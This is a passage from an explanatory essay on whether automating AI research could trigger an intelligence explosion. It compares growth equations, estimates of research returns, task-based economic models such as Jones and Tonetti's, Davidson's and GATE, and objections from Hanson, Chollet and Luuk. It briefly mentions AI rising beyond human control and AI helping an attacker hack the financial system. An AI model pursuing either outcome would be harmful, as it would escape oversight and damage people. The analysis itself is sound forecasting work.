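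An insight could also set off Good's process by pushing a system past a threshold, which Yudkowsky compared to the critical point of a nuclear reactor. If each fission sets off 0.99 further fissions on average, the reaction shrinks to less than a twenty-thousandth of its original size after a thousand rounds. If the average is 1.01, the reaction grows about 21,000-fold in the same number of rounds. Designers might see almost no difference between a system just below the threshold and one just above it.

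Hanson replied that innovation rarely works this way, and that most progress comes from many small improvements, each useful in a limited setting, which people copy, sell and publish. A project with one brilliant idea would still need the thousands of lesser ideas that others have accumulated, and others would soon learn the brilliant one. He also expected an intelligent machine to need a great deal of specific knowledge, which no single insight could supply. On this view, machines that improve machines would speed up a whole industry or economy, and no single project would get far ahead of the rest of the world.

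The history of language models supports part of each position. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports figures from Gundlach and colleagues, who accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes that bring larger benefits at larger scale contributed a factor of 2,700, or more than eleven of the nearly thirteen doublings. One such change was the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. So a few ideas seem to have mattered a great deal, as Yudkowsky expected. But the benefit arrived over several years, as companies trained larger models, and no project had exclusive use of the transformer, because Google researchers published the design in 2017.

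### The growth equation

Recent work expresses Good's unstated step as an equation for the growth of AI:

dA/dt = kA^r

A measures how good AI systems are, and dA/dt is the rate at which A rises. The constant k sets the initial pace, and the exponent r sets how strongly a better system speeds up further improvement. If r is 0, A rises by the same amount every year. If r is 1, A doubles at regular intervals, like savings at a fixed rate of interest. Each doubling takes less time than the one before if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1. Good's unstated step amounts to assuming that r is at least 1.

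Suppose that A starts at 1 and that k is 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, with time in years. The solutions for three values of r are:

- for r = 0.5, √A = 1 + 0.3465t
- for r = 1, A = e^(0.693t)
- for r = 1.5, 1/√A = 1 − 0.3465t

After 2.885 years, 0.3465t equals 1. In the first case, √A is then 2, so A is 4. In the second, A is e², or about 7.4. In the third, 1/√A has fallen to zero, so A has grown past every finite number.

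| Years | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 2 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 4 | 10.6 |
| 2.5 | 3.5 | 5.7 | 56 |
| 2.8 | 3.9 | 7.0 | about 1,100 |
| 2.885 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

All three curves start at the same speed. After three months, A is 1.18, 1.19 or 1.20. These values are too close to tell apart with ordinary, noisy data.

A curve that rises without limit as it approaches a definite date has a vertical asymptote, or singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects A to actually become infinite. An equation can describe a process well for a time and then fail, just as exponential growth describes bacteria in a dish until the food runs out. The claim is only that AI might follow such a curve for long enough to become vastly more capable.

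### Deriving the exponent

The exponent comes from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ (lambda) describes crowding. Researchers who work at the same time duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate, so doubling their number less than doubles progress. If λ is 0.7, twice as many researchers make about 1.6 times as much progress. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were 0, a fixed group of researchers would improve technology by the same percentage every year. If β is 0.5, that percentage falls by about 30% each time technology doubles.

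With a fixed number of human researchers, growth slows down. The loop changes this because better software supplies more researchers. Suppose that AI can do all of the research, that a company has a fixed amount of computing power C, and that A measures how efficiently its software uses that power. The company can then run L = CA AI researchers. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ × (CA)^λ × A^(1−β) = δC^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

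This is the growth equation again, with k = δC^λ and r = 1 + λ − β, so r is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, r is 1.2. Each doubling of efficiency then doubles the workforce, which multiplies research output by 1.62, but ideas also get harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 1.41. The net effect is that the growth rate rises by about 15% with each doubling.

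Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that OpenAI could run AI systems equivalent to 20 million researchers, though the number could be ten times higher or lower. They estimate that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day, and divide that by the roughly 500,000 tokens that AI systems produced on research tasks in runs of up to eight hours. This assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers would cost no more to run than current ones.

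### Estimates for software

Most published estimates give the ratio λ/β, which exceeds 1 exactly when the exponent does. The ratio is roughly the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles.

The best estimates come from Ho and Whitfill, who in 2025 compared efficiency growth in three areas of AI research with growth in the research workforce. Their central estimate is 1.89 for language models, with a 90% range from 1.07 to 3.21, and 1.26 for computer vision, with a range from 0.73 to 2.09. The range for the third area is wider. Tadepalli lists other estimates, including 0.83 for computer chess and a range of 1 to 4 for Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which argued that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Most central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below it.

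Chan and colleagues work out what Ho and Whitfill's averages would imply. With λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, the exponent is 1.39, and each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth at the original pace would take about five weeks. The equation puts infinitely many more doublings in the following two months, so it must stop being accurate by then.

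The estimate of 1.40 for λ is doubtful because λ cannot exceed 1 in Jones's model, where crowding makes each extra researcher less productive. A value of 1.40 would mean that researchers make one another more productive as their numbers grow. More likely, some of the progress attributed to researchers had another cause. Chan and colleagues suggest computing power, which grew rapidly over the same years, because many improvements work only at large scale. With a fixed stock of chips, the same research effort would have achieved less. The data determine the ratio of λ to β better than either number, so lowering λ to 1 would also lower β, to about 0.72, and leave an exponent of 1.28. Correcting for computing power could lower the exponent further.

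The data have other problems. Ho and Whitfill measured the computation needed to train a model, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the computation needed to use a trained model. They counted researchers from the author lists of published papers, which misses people in neighbouring fields. Most estimates also omit improvements that developers make after the main training run, so the true value could be higher. Economists have tested such equations on growth of a few percent a year, and nobody knows whether the equations hold at the rates an explosion would involve.

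These estimates also assume that AI already does all of the research. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the loop is before then by multiplying the strengths of its three links: how far research effort raises efficiency, how far efficiency raises capability, and how far capability raises research effort. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. On their figures, the loop sustains its own acceleration if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Even if AI had made researchers four times as productive over that period, which Cunningham and colleagues consider an overestimate, the gain would have been about 9% per point. That is an average, though, and the gain per point may have increased recently. AI's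 share of the research at Anthropic rose sharply during 2026.

### Growth without an asymptote

In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, every exponent above 1 produces an asymptote, which suggests that growth faster than exponential must always end in one. Ord shows that this is a result of using a power of A. Under the equation

dA/dt = A log A

the percentage growth rate is log A, which never stops rising, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. If A starts at 2, it reaches 6.6 after one year, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three and about 27 quadrillion after four. Yet it is finite at every date.

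The lengths of the doublings explain the difference. When r is 1.5, each doubling takes 71% as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into a finite time (2.885 years in the earlier example). Under A log A, the first four doublings take 0.69, 0.41, 0.29 and 0.22 years. Later ones keep getting shorter, but too slowly for their sum to have a limit. This kind of growth could arise if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of that number, because researchers learn a little from one another.

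Few rules for smooth growth give a curve that rises faster than an exponential without reaching a vertical asymptote. Many more do once the model includes the time that each round of improvement takes. A differential equation describes a system that benefits from each tiny improvement immediately, but AI systems have to design, train and deploy a successor before it can contribute. Ord calls the time one such cycle takes the "generation time".

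If the first generation takes one year, the second half a year, the third a quarter, and so on, ten generations take 1.998 years and infinitely many take two. A then becomes infinite at the end of the second year, even if each generation adds only one point. If every generation instead takes half a year, only four fit into two years. In that time, A reaches 16 if it starts at 1 and doubles with each generation, or 65,536 if it starts at 2 and is squared each time. No rule could make it infinite by then, because four finite improvements have a finite total.

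Ord proves that an asymptote requires the generation times to have a finite sum and the improvements to eventually carry A past every limit. Generation times can approach zero without having a finite sum. For example, if successive generations take 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, their total time grows without limit.

In practice, generation times probably cannot approach zero. Major training runs can now take three months or more, and a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips might take decades to develop. AI can rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but the benefits would soon run out without changes to the model itself. Ord therefore finds it plausible that an explosion would have several phases. Growth would speed up as machines took over the research and shortened the generations, then settle into a much faster exponential once the generations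 could get no shorter. Finally, it would level off near some ceiling, which could be well below the highest intelligence that physics allows.

Such a rise could still be sudden for everyone else. If AI made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve of progress, a decade of progress would take a year. When each generation of AI takes a long time to develop, progress can look even more abrupt from outside, because each release includes more of it.

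The choice of scale matters less for asymptotes than for other kinds of growth. If A goes to infinity at some date, so does its logarithm. If A instead grows at a rate of A log A, it grows faster than exponentially, but its logarithm grows only exponentially. An asymptote can still be uninteresting if the measure is narrow. For example, the average time between a system's mistakes becomes infinite when the system is perfectly reliable, but a system could be perfectly reliable on a fixed set of tasks and still be unable to do others. Ord notes that METR's time horizon, the length of task that a system completes half the time, is a measure of roughly this kind.

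### Efficiency and intelligence

In the derivation above, A measures how efficiently software uses computing power. Doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers without changing their ability. Ord says that such models describe a "labour explosion", and that nobody has yet properly modelled an intelligence explosion. He regards the models' results as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

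Tadepalli, writing in October 2026, objects that such models treat quantity as a substitute for quality. They imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power. In this model, an explosion requires both to improve fast enough, and neither can make up for the other.

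If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. With half of the tasks automated, even unlimited AI labour would make research only about six times as productive as with people alone, under Tadepalli's central assumption about how well one task can substitute for another. With 90% automated, the limit is about 370 times. If only capability improves, a fixed supply of computing power has to cover a growing number of tasks. The total supply of AI labour doesn't grow, while ideas keep getting harder to find.

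Tadepalli estimated the returns to research for both efficiency and capability, where a value above 1 means that each step of progress adds more research capacity than the next step needs. The efficiency of AI on fixed tasks has grown slightly faster than the research workforce, which gives returns of 1.07, with a 95% range from 0.45 to 2.52. For capability, Tadepalli assumed that AI automates shorter tasks before longer ones and that research tasks vary in length as METR's test tasks do. Under these assumptions, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work still done by people. Tadepalli then removed the part of the trend that came from more computing power and estimated returns of 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22.

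Both central estimates are above 1, though the one for efficiency barely is. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from ranges that reflect the published evidence, both returns were above 1 in 49% of 200,000 draws. That share depends on how he chose the ranges, so it should not be read as the probability of an explosion. A more robust result is that efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of the draws. How fast AI becomes more efficient to run may therefore matter more than how fast it learns new tasks.

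The model only partly distinguishes intelligence from quantity. If an AI system became better than any person at choosing research directions, this would count in the model as higher efficiency at that task, as if many adequate choices could replace one brilliant one. Tadepalli acknowledges this, and notes that the model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments. AI also never automates the last task in the model, so the model cannot be used to describe what would happen if it did.

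A loop could also accelerate in one narrow area and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues consider a training process with two necessary stages, only one of which AI can improve. If the stages cost the same, making one free halves the total cost, but there is no further saving until AI can improve the other too. They call this a growth spurt. They also think AI might accelerate on work whose answers can be checked quickly, such as optimising code, without improving as fast at the broader abilities that most of the economy needs.

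### Chollet's objection

François Chollet argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion was implausible. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) places him among the critics who hold that fundamental constraints or diminishing returns would prevent a rapid rise beyond human comprehension and control. Chollet pointed out that science already improves itself, because discoveries lead to better instruments and computers, which help scientists make more discoveries. Yet science advances at a roughly steady pace, even though it uses ever more people and money. He also argued that most of what a person can do depends on language, books, tools and other people, so a better brain would not achieve much by itself.

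The historical record supports the first part. In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, keeping up the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers. But the discoveries in those fields did not add researchers, since a better variety of wheat cannot do the work of a plant breeder and a faster chip only helps an engineer. The American research workforce took seven decades to grow a hundredfold. Chan and colleagues estimate that a fully automated AI workforce could grow that much within months or years, from efficiency gains at the current pace. The growth equation already includes diminishing returns, as β. Chollet's examples show that β is substantial, but not that it outweighs λ when the number of researchers grows this quickly.

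Whether the pace looks steady also depends on the measure. Chess programs have risen steadily in Elo ratings, but this means their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Nobody has a natural unit of scientific progress that would settle whether science as a whole advances linearly.

Chollet's point about surroundings applies less to a language model than to a lone brain in a laboratory, because the model has trained on much of what civilisation has written down and a company can run millions of copies that work together. The point still applies to knowledge that nobody has written down and that AI can get only by experiment.

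### Limits on computation and experiments

AI research relies on experiments. Researchers test an idea by training models with and without it. In 2024, such experiments and other exploratory work took about 90% of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development. If the number of AI researchers rises a hundredfold while the number of chips stays the same, each researcher has a hundredth as much computing power for experiments.

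How much this would slow the loop depends on whether small experiments can show what will work in large models. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, an explosion through software alone is not possible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms would not remove this obstacle, because they would reduce the computing power needed for the experiments and for the largest runs by the same factor. But researchers can already predict some features of large models from very small ones, and AI researchers might get better at it. Attempts to estimate how far extra researchers can replace extra computing power have been inconclusive.

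A fixed stock of chips could also limit what better algorithms achieve. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals training computation T multiplied by either T or algorithm quality A, whichever is smaller. If T is 10, raising A from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100, and any further improvement in A has no effect. This is a serious worry because a large share of past gains came from scale-dependent changes. But Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large scale because they expected more computing power every year. With a fixed supply, researchers would have had reason to look for different ones.

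Companies could buy more chips with the revenue from better AI, but factories and data centres take years to build. Data may also run short, because the supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly to support even current progress beyond 2028. In mathematics and programming, AI systems can already generate their own attempts and learn from which ones succeed. Much of AI research allows the same quick feedback, though biology often does not.

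Another limit is how much work can happen at once. In Jones's equation, doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same factor, even if there are already a billion of them. But some problems have steps that researchers can only take in order. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that this adds a condition for an explosion, beyond how fast ideas get harder to find and how strongly better software increases the research workforce. If the condition fails, a forecast based on correct historical estimates of λ and β could still be wrong.

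### When intelligence speeds up discovery

Hendrik Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that intelligence speeds up discovery only where there is much to search. His November 2026 paper takes aim at the kind of takeoff that Yudkowsky described in 2008, in which "self-improvement reaches superintelligence on a timescale of weeks or less" after the critical point. Luuk treats research as a search among hypotheses and intelligence as skill in choosing which one to test. A researcher with skill s picks the best available hypothesis with probability s and otherwise picks at random. If a fraction p of the hypotheses would lead to progress, the chance that the next test succeeds is

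s + (1 − s)p

If half of the hypotheses are good, a superintelligent researcher with s = 0.9 has a 0.95 chance of success and an ordinary one with s = 0.1 has a 0.55 chance, so the superintelligent researcher is only 1.7 times as fast. If one hypothesis in a hundred is good, the chances are 0.901 and 0.109, and the superintelligent researcher is 8.3 times as fast. The ratio of their speeds can never exceed 0.9/0.1, or 9, however rare good hypotheses become.

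Even a large advantage in skill might not mean rapid progress, because every test takes time. In Luuk's simulations, an agent that chose tests perfectly needed 9.4 units of time to make every available discovery in a digital setting and 902 in a physical one, where each test took a hundred times as long. When some steps in the digital setting needed slow official approval, superintelligence's advantage over ordinary skill fell from 8.6 times to 2.8 times.

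The ceiling of 9 follows from the way Luuk defines the two researchers. The ordinary one finds the best hypothesis a tenth of the time, no matter how many bad ones surround it, but on a really hard problem an ordinary researcher's skill might be close to zero. When Luuk compares superintelligence with a researcher whose s is 0.0009, the ceiling is 1,000, and the advantage in the simulations reached 82 times. The model also assumes that intelligence has no effect on the tests, whereas a clever researcher might design one experiment that settles ten questions, replace a slow measurement with a calculation, or run many tests side by side. Even a ninefold speed-up would fit ten years of discoveries into about thirteen months.

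Luuk accepts that experiments are a much weaker obstacle in purely digital fields. AI research is mostly digital, and many of its tests take minutes or hours. Its slowest test is a full training run, which shows whether a new design works at the largest scale. If no run can be shorter than a month, researchers can build at most twelve generations of models one after another in a year, however intelligent they are. How suddenly AI improves then depends on how much better each generation is than the last.

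## The theory that tasks are automated one by one

The simplest form of the growth equation applies only once AI does all of the research. Until then, machines do some of the tasks and people do the rest. Economists describe all kinds of work this way, using task models in which output depends on a long list of tasks, each done by a person or a machine. In these models, automation means that a machine takes over a task a person used to do.

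### The list of tasks

The economist Joseph Zeira published an early task model in 1998. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, set out a simple form of it, in which total output is

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

K is the stock of machines and other capital, L is the number of workers and A is the general level of technology. The exponent α is the share of tasks, weighted by importance, that machines do. In the long run, income per person grows at g/(1−α), where g is the growth rate of A. If technology improves by 1% a year, income per person grows by 1.5% a year when machines do a third of the tasks and by 2% when they do half.

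Under this theory, automation should have raised both economic growth and the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. In the United States, both stayed fairly stable for most of the twentieth century, although machines kept taking over tasks. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo explained this with a model in which researchers can either automate an existing task or discover a new one for people to do. If new tasks appear as fast as machines take over old ones, the automated fraction of tasks stays the same, and so do growth and the capital share.

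In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) keep the list of tasks fixed and define each task broadly. Farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. New activities, such as entering data into a spreadsheet, count as new ways of doing old tasks. A fixed list gives "the percentage of tasks automated" a clear meaning, but it also assumes that there is a last task to automate. If the list keeps growing, machines could do every task on the 2020 list and people would still have work.

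The order in which machines take over tasks is usually explained by the distinction between routine and nonroutine tasks that David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane drew in 2003. Ordinary software can do routine tasks, whose rules a programmer can write down, but it struggles with nonroutine ones. AI extends automation to nonroutine work like driving and to skilled work like radiology and legal services.

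### Weak links

Charles Jones, who co-wrote both models, often points out that an ordinary desk computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) relates this to the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, when the failure of a single seal, an O-ring, destroyed a machine whose other parts worked. Economists call a task a weak link if, like the seal, it limits the result however well everything else goes.

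The standard formula for weak links is

Y = (a₁Y₁^ρ + a₂Y₂^ρ + … + aₙYₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y₁ is the amount of the first task done, a₁ is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is 1, the formula becomes Zeira's, and unlimited output of one task makes total output unlimited. When σ is below 1, tasks are poor substitutes and ρ is negative, so a task with unlimited output contributes zero to the sum in the brackets, and the other tasks determine total output.

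If two tasks are equally important and σ is 1/2, which makes ρ equal to −1, then one unit of each gives an output of 1. With the second task held at one unit, doubling the first raises output to 1.33, and increasing it tenfold raises output to 1.82. Output can't exceed 2, however much the first task increases.

Jones and Tonetti use this formula to estimate how much a perfect machine would add to the economy. If tasks that make up a share s of all costs become infinitely productive, output rises by a factor of (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)). Software accounts for about 2% of the American economy, so automating it perfectly would raise output by about 2% if σ is 1/2. Cognitive work accounts for perhaps a third. Automating all of it perfectly would raise output by less than a fifth if σ is 0.3, the value they prefer, but would more than triple output if σ is 3/4. These figures hold the output of every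 other task fixed, so they exclude what displaced office workers would produce in other jobs.

Spending also shifts towards the weak links. As machines make food and manufactured goods cheap, people spend a smaller share of their income on them and a larger share on services that have hardly become more efficient. The economist William Baumol described this pattern in the 1960s. Aghion and colleagues conclude that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

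### Ten tasks

Suppose making a product takes ten one-hour tasks, and one worker does them all. If machines do a fraction f of the work instantly, the worker makes the product 1/(1−f) times as fast.

| Tasks reduced to zero time | Hours per product | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 9 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 8 | 2 | 5 |
| 9 | 1 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | no limit |

If machines take over one task a year, output doubles in the first five years, growing about 15% a year. It then rises fivefold in the next four, and in the tenth year human labor no longer limits it. Growth accelerates even though each year's machine saves the same amount of work, one hour.

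Real machines take some time to do a task, so automating the last one raises output by less than it would if they were instant. If a machine is ten times as fast as the worker at every task, automating nine of the ten tasks makes the work 5.3 times as fast, and automating all ten makes it 10 times as fast. The last task doesn't quite double output. If the machine is a hundred times as fast, automating the last task takes the work from 9.2 to 100 times as fast. Automating the last task raises output the most when machines are already much faster than people at the others.

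The outcome also depends on whether the remaining tasks get harder to automate. If they do, and machines therefore take over only a tenth of the *remaining* work each year, the worker speeds up by 11% every year and never reaches a last task. In a simulation of this kind of economy by Aghion and colleagues, machines end up doing nearly everything and growth settles at a steady rate. People still earn about two thirds of all income, because the few tasks left to them limit total output.

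Automation that proceeds one task at a time can produce steady growth, or years of mild effects followed by an abrupt rise. Even if the incremental view is entirely right about the causes, it may be wrong about how suddenly the effects appear.

### How long the mild period could last

Jones and Tonetti applied their model to American history and then used it to simulate the future. They estimate that if businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, but had kept improving the machines they already used, the country would have lost 87% of its later productivity growth. Better machines for old tasks did little by themselves, because other tasks limited output.

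In the forward simulations, better machines also help researchers find ideas, which lead to more automation. In one version, AI continues the historical pattern. Growth reaches only about 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than under constant growth. Jones and Tonetti ran this version with three endings: machines eventually do every task, they never manage the last 3%, or they approach 100% without reaching it. Growth eventually explodes in the first case and falls towards the rate at which people themselves improve in the second. The three cases are indistinguishable for the first 75 years.

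The other version assumes that machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Under that assumption, growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

The historical estimates are sensitive to the assumed rate of automation, which Jones and Tonetti derived by asking ChatGPT's research tool which tasks businesses had automated in which years. When they halved that rate, their lower estimate of how much faster machines improve than people fell from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1 for business as a whole. The model also bases the speed of AI on past machines, which Bayesian Investor objects to in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026). Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, on the view that automation will come earlier than Jones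 is willing to consider. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes the disagreement between the two groups largely to how seriously each takes weak links.

In *AI & Jobs*, Leicht expects AI to look at first like any earlier wave of automation, with workers moving to tasks that machines do badly. Broad displacement would begin only when AI systems need no human help in their own fields and workers have too few other fields to move to. Leicht guesses that perhaps five years would separate the two phases. During those years, anyone who had warned of mass displacement would appear to have been wrong, which would mislead people trying to judge which camp is right.

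AI could cause harm before it speeds up economic growth. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that faster growth requires machines to take over the vast majority of weak links, but an attacker can do great damage by breaking one. An AI system that is superhuman at software alone could help someone hack the financial system.

### Davidson's model of AI research

Tom Davidson's model in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) combines the two views by treating AI research itself as a list of tasks. The model measures AI progress in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. Davidson guesses that AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them, though he considers anything from ten times to 100 million times plausible.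 In the model, takeoff lasts as long as the industry takes to get from the smaller amount to the larger.

Better algorithms, cheaper chips and more spending increase effective compute. In a rough calculation that assumes no help from AI, effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, so crossing four orders of magnitude takes eight years. In a more careful simulation with additional bottlenecks, the crossing takes about twelve years. If AI takes over research tasks during the crossing, it takes about five. Davidson then ran the simulation many times with randomly drawn values for the uncertain inputs, which gave the three-year median. The crossing took less than 0.8 years in a tenth of the runs and more than 12.5 years in another tenth.

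In this model, abilities improve continuously with effective compute, and AI takes over tasks in order of difficulty. Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* still gives about a 15% chance of a takeoff shorter than a year, because even continuous improvement could be very steep. The three-year estimate refers to what AI could readily do. He expects its actual use to take about ten years to spread from 20% to more than 95% of economic tasks, provided that people keep control of it.

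Davidson acknowledged that the model assumes existing methods are enough for AGI, given sufficient computing power, and that it leaves out data shortages and deployment delays. Its weakest input is the estimate of how much computing power AGI requires. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), both Davidson and Epoch AI followed a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, who based her estimate on what it would take to train something like a human brain. Davidson's central estimate was 10^36 operations with 2020 algorithms, which put the median date for AGI at 2043. He noted that a requirement of 10^31 would make takeoff significantly faster.

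Later models have separated parts of the problem. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, published in 2025, starts from AI that can already automate AI research and examines more closely how large the initial speed-up would be and how far software could improve before reaching its limits. It leaves out new hardware, rising spending and partial automation. Tadepalli's model includes partial automation again and has separate terms for capability and efficiency, which Davidson had combined in a single quantity.

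### GATE

Epoch AI extended the same idea to the whole economy. In *GATE* (2025), investment buys computing power, computing power lets AI take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. The list of tasks is fixed. Users can choose whether workers whose tasks are automated all move to the remaining tasks or all stop working.

The model's announcement, Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), reports that the world could automate most tasks within two decades, with economic growth at 2 to 20 times its usual 3% a year during that period. It also lists two generous assumptions, that enough computing power eventually automates any task and that AI without a body can replace people even where the work would require a robot.

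In the GATE model, economic growth speeds up long before AI automates the last task. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth may exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and 30% a year when it has automated somewhere between 50% and 70%. This surprised them, because they had expected weak links to hold growth back for longer.

GATE's results differ from Jones and Tonetti's partly because of σ, which is about 0.6 in GATE's default settings. In Jones and Tonetti's formula, perfect automation of 30% of the economy raises output by about 17% when σ is 0.3 and by about 73% when it is 0.6. A 73% increase within a few years would be explosive by historical standards, even if growth then slowed until AI took over more tasks. But σ cannot explain the whole difference, because Potlogea and Ho still found large accelerations with much tighter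 bottlenecks. In GATE, the world can also build enormous numbers of "digital workers" very quickly.

The default forecasts were wrong about the near term. GATE's optimal AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, when a commitment of $500 billion was big news, and its growth forecast for 2027 was 23%, which Potlogea and Ho called extremely unlikely. They tried three optional corrections to account for developers who capture only part of the benefit, investors who are uncertain, and workers who cannot change tasks. With all three switched on, growth at 40% automation was 12%, about the peak rate of the fastest-growing East Asian economies in the last century. They regard the results as qualitative, and conclude that neither confident sceptics of explosive growth nor confident believers in it have a good case.

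### AI as a set of services

These models count automated tasks regardless of what kind of system does them. Davidson's definition of AGI allows for many narrow systems working together, and he thinks his model fits this reading better than it fits a single general machine.

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, had described such a world in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Engineers improve AI by gathering data, designing networks, training them and testing the results, and software can increasingly do each of these tasks. Drexler argued that AI could therefore speed up AI research without any machine that rewrites itself. The outcome would be what he called comprehensive AI services, a growing collection of systems that each do a bounded job, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. One of the services would be developing new services.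 Together they could do whatever people asked at a superhuman level, though none would need general intelligence or long-term goals of its own.

Drexler argued that people would not need to build a single general agent to get the benefits of one, and that advanced services would probably exist first, though he did not claim that such an agent was impossible. In his account, abilities arrive service by service, so no particular machine marks the arrival of AGI. But the collection of services could improve very fast, because the services that develop other services would be improving too.

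Developers have since moved partly away from building a separate system for each task. A single language model can now translate, write programs and draft contracts. Drexler could answer that a company may still use a broadly trained model for one bounded job at a time. That answer is weaker for long projects, which require deciding which services to call and what to do when one of them fails. A system that makes these decisions for months in pursuit of a goal is hard to distinguish from an agent.

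### Whether the list holds up

Automating one task often changes the others, which the ten-task calculation ignores. A lawyer who drafts a contract learns things about the deal that help in negotiating it, and a lawyer who receives a machine's draft has to read it closely. Suppose that each automated task leaves twelve minutes of checking. Checking is then a new task for people and a weak link that limits the gain. Automating nine tasks makes the worker 3.6 times as fast, compared with 10 times in the simple calculation, and automating all ten raises this only to 5 times.

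A general learner creates the opposite problem for the model, because it may take over many tasks at once. If seven of the ten tasks require remembering what happened last month, and machines can't do that, automation stops at three tasks and a speed of 1.4. A machine with a good memory could then take over the other seven together, so automation would jump after a long pause. This can't happen in Davidson's model or in GATE, because in both AI works through the list smoothly as computing power grows. How many tasks depend on the same missing abilities is an empirical question that can't be settled from a list of job titles.

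The last tasks are probably harder for machines than the earlier ones. Davidson expects AI to do best where training data are plentiful, answers are easy to check and mistakes do little harm, leaving people with work that has none of these advantages. This favours the gentler curve, on which each step takes longer than the one before. He used to worry more that the final 10% of tasks would delay full automation. He now thinks that AI able to do 90% of cognitive tasks would speed up research and attract so much investment that AI would soon do the rest.

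Businesses can also get rid of a task without automating it. An online shop, for example, doesn't need anyone to arrange a window display. If firms can redesign their work in this way, σ is higher in the long run than it appears in the short run, and the weak links lose value as firms learn to do without them. Aghion and colleagues show that if σ is 1, incomes can become infinite in finite time with only half of the tasks in production and research automated, provided that new ideas raise output strongly enough.

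Other tasks keep their value because a person does them. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people will probably do for decades, such as running a kindergarten class, helping a patient with dementia through a confused night and playing professional sport. If such work makes up 5% of the economy, machines do the rest perfectly and σ is 0.3, their formula has output rising to about 3.6 times its starting level and then growing only slowly. AI research contains little work of this kind, so an AI company could automate its last research task while the wider economy still depended on nurses and kindergarten teachers.

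## Whether abilities appear abruptly during training

Davidson's model and GATE both assume smooth progress. Researchers can test that assumption on real language models by comparing finished models of different sizes, or by saving copies of one model as it trains and testing each copy. Some abilities have appeared abruptly in both kinds of experiment. Researchers disagree about how many of these jumps result from how they score the answers. Jumps in single skills also don't necessarily produce a jump in general ability.

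### Reports of emergent abilities

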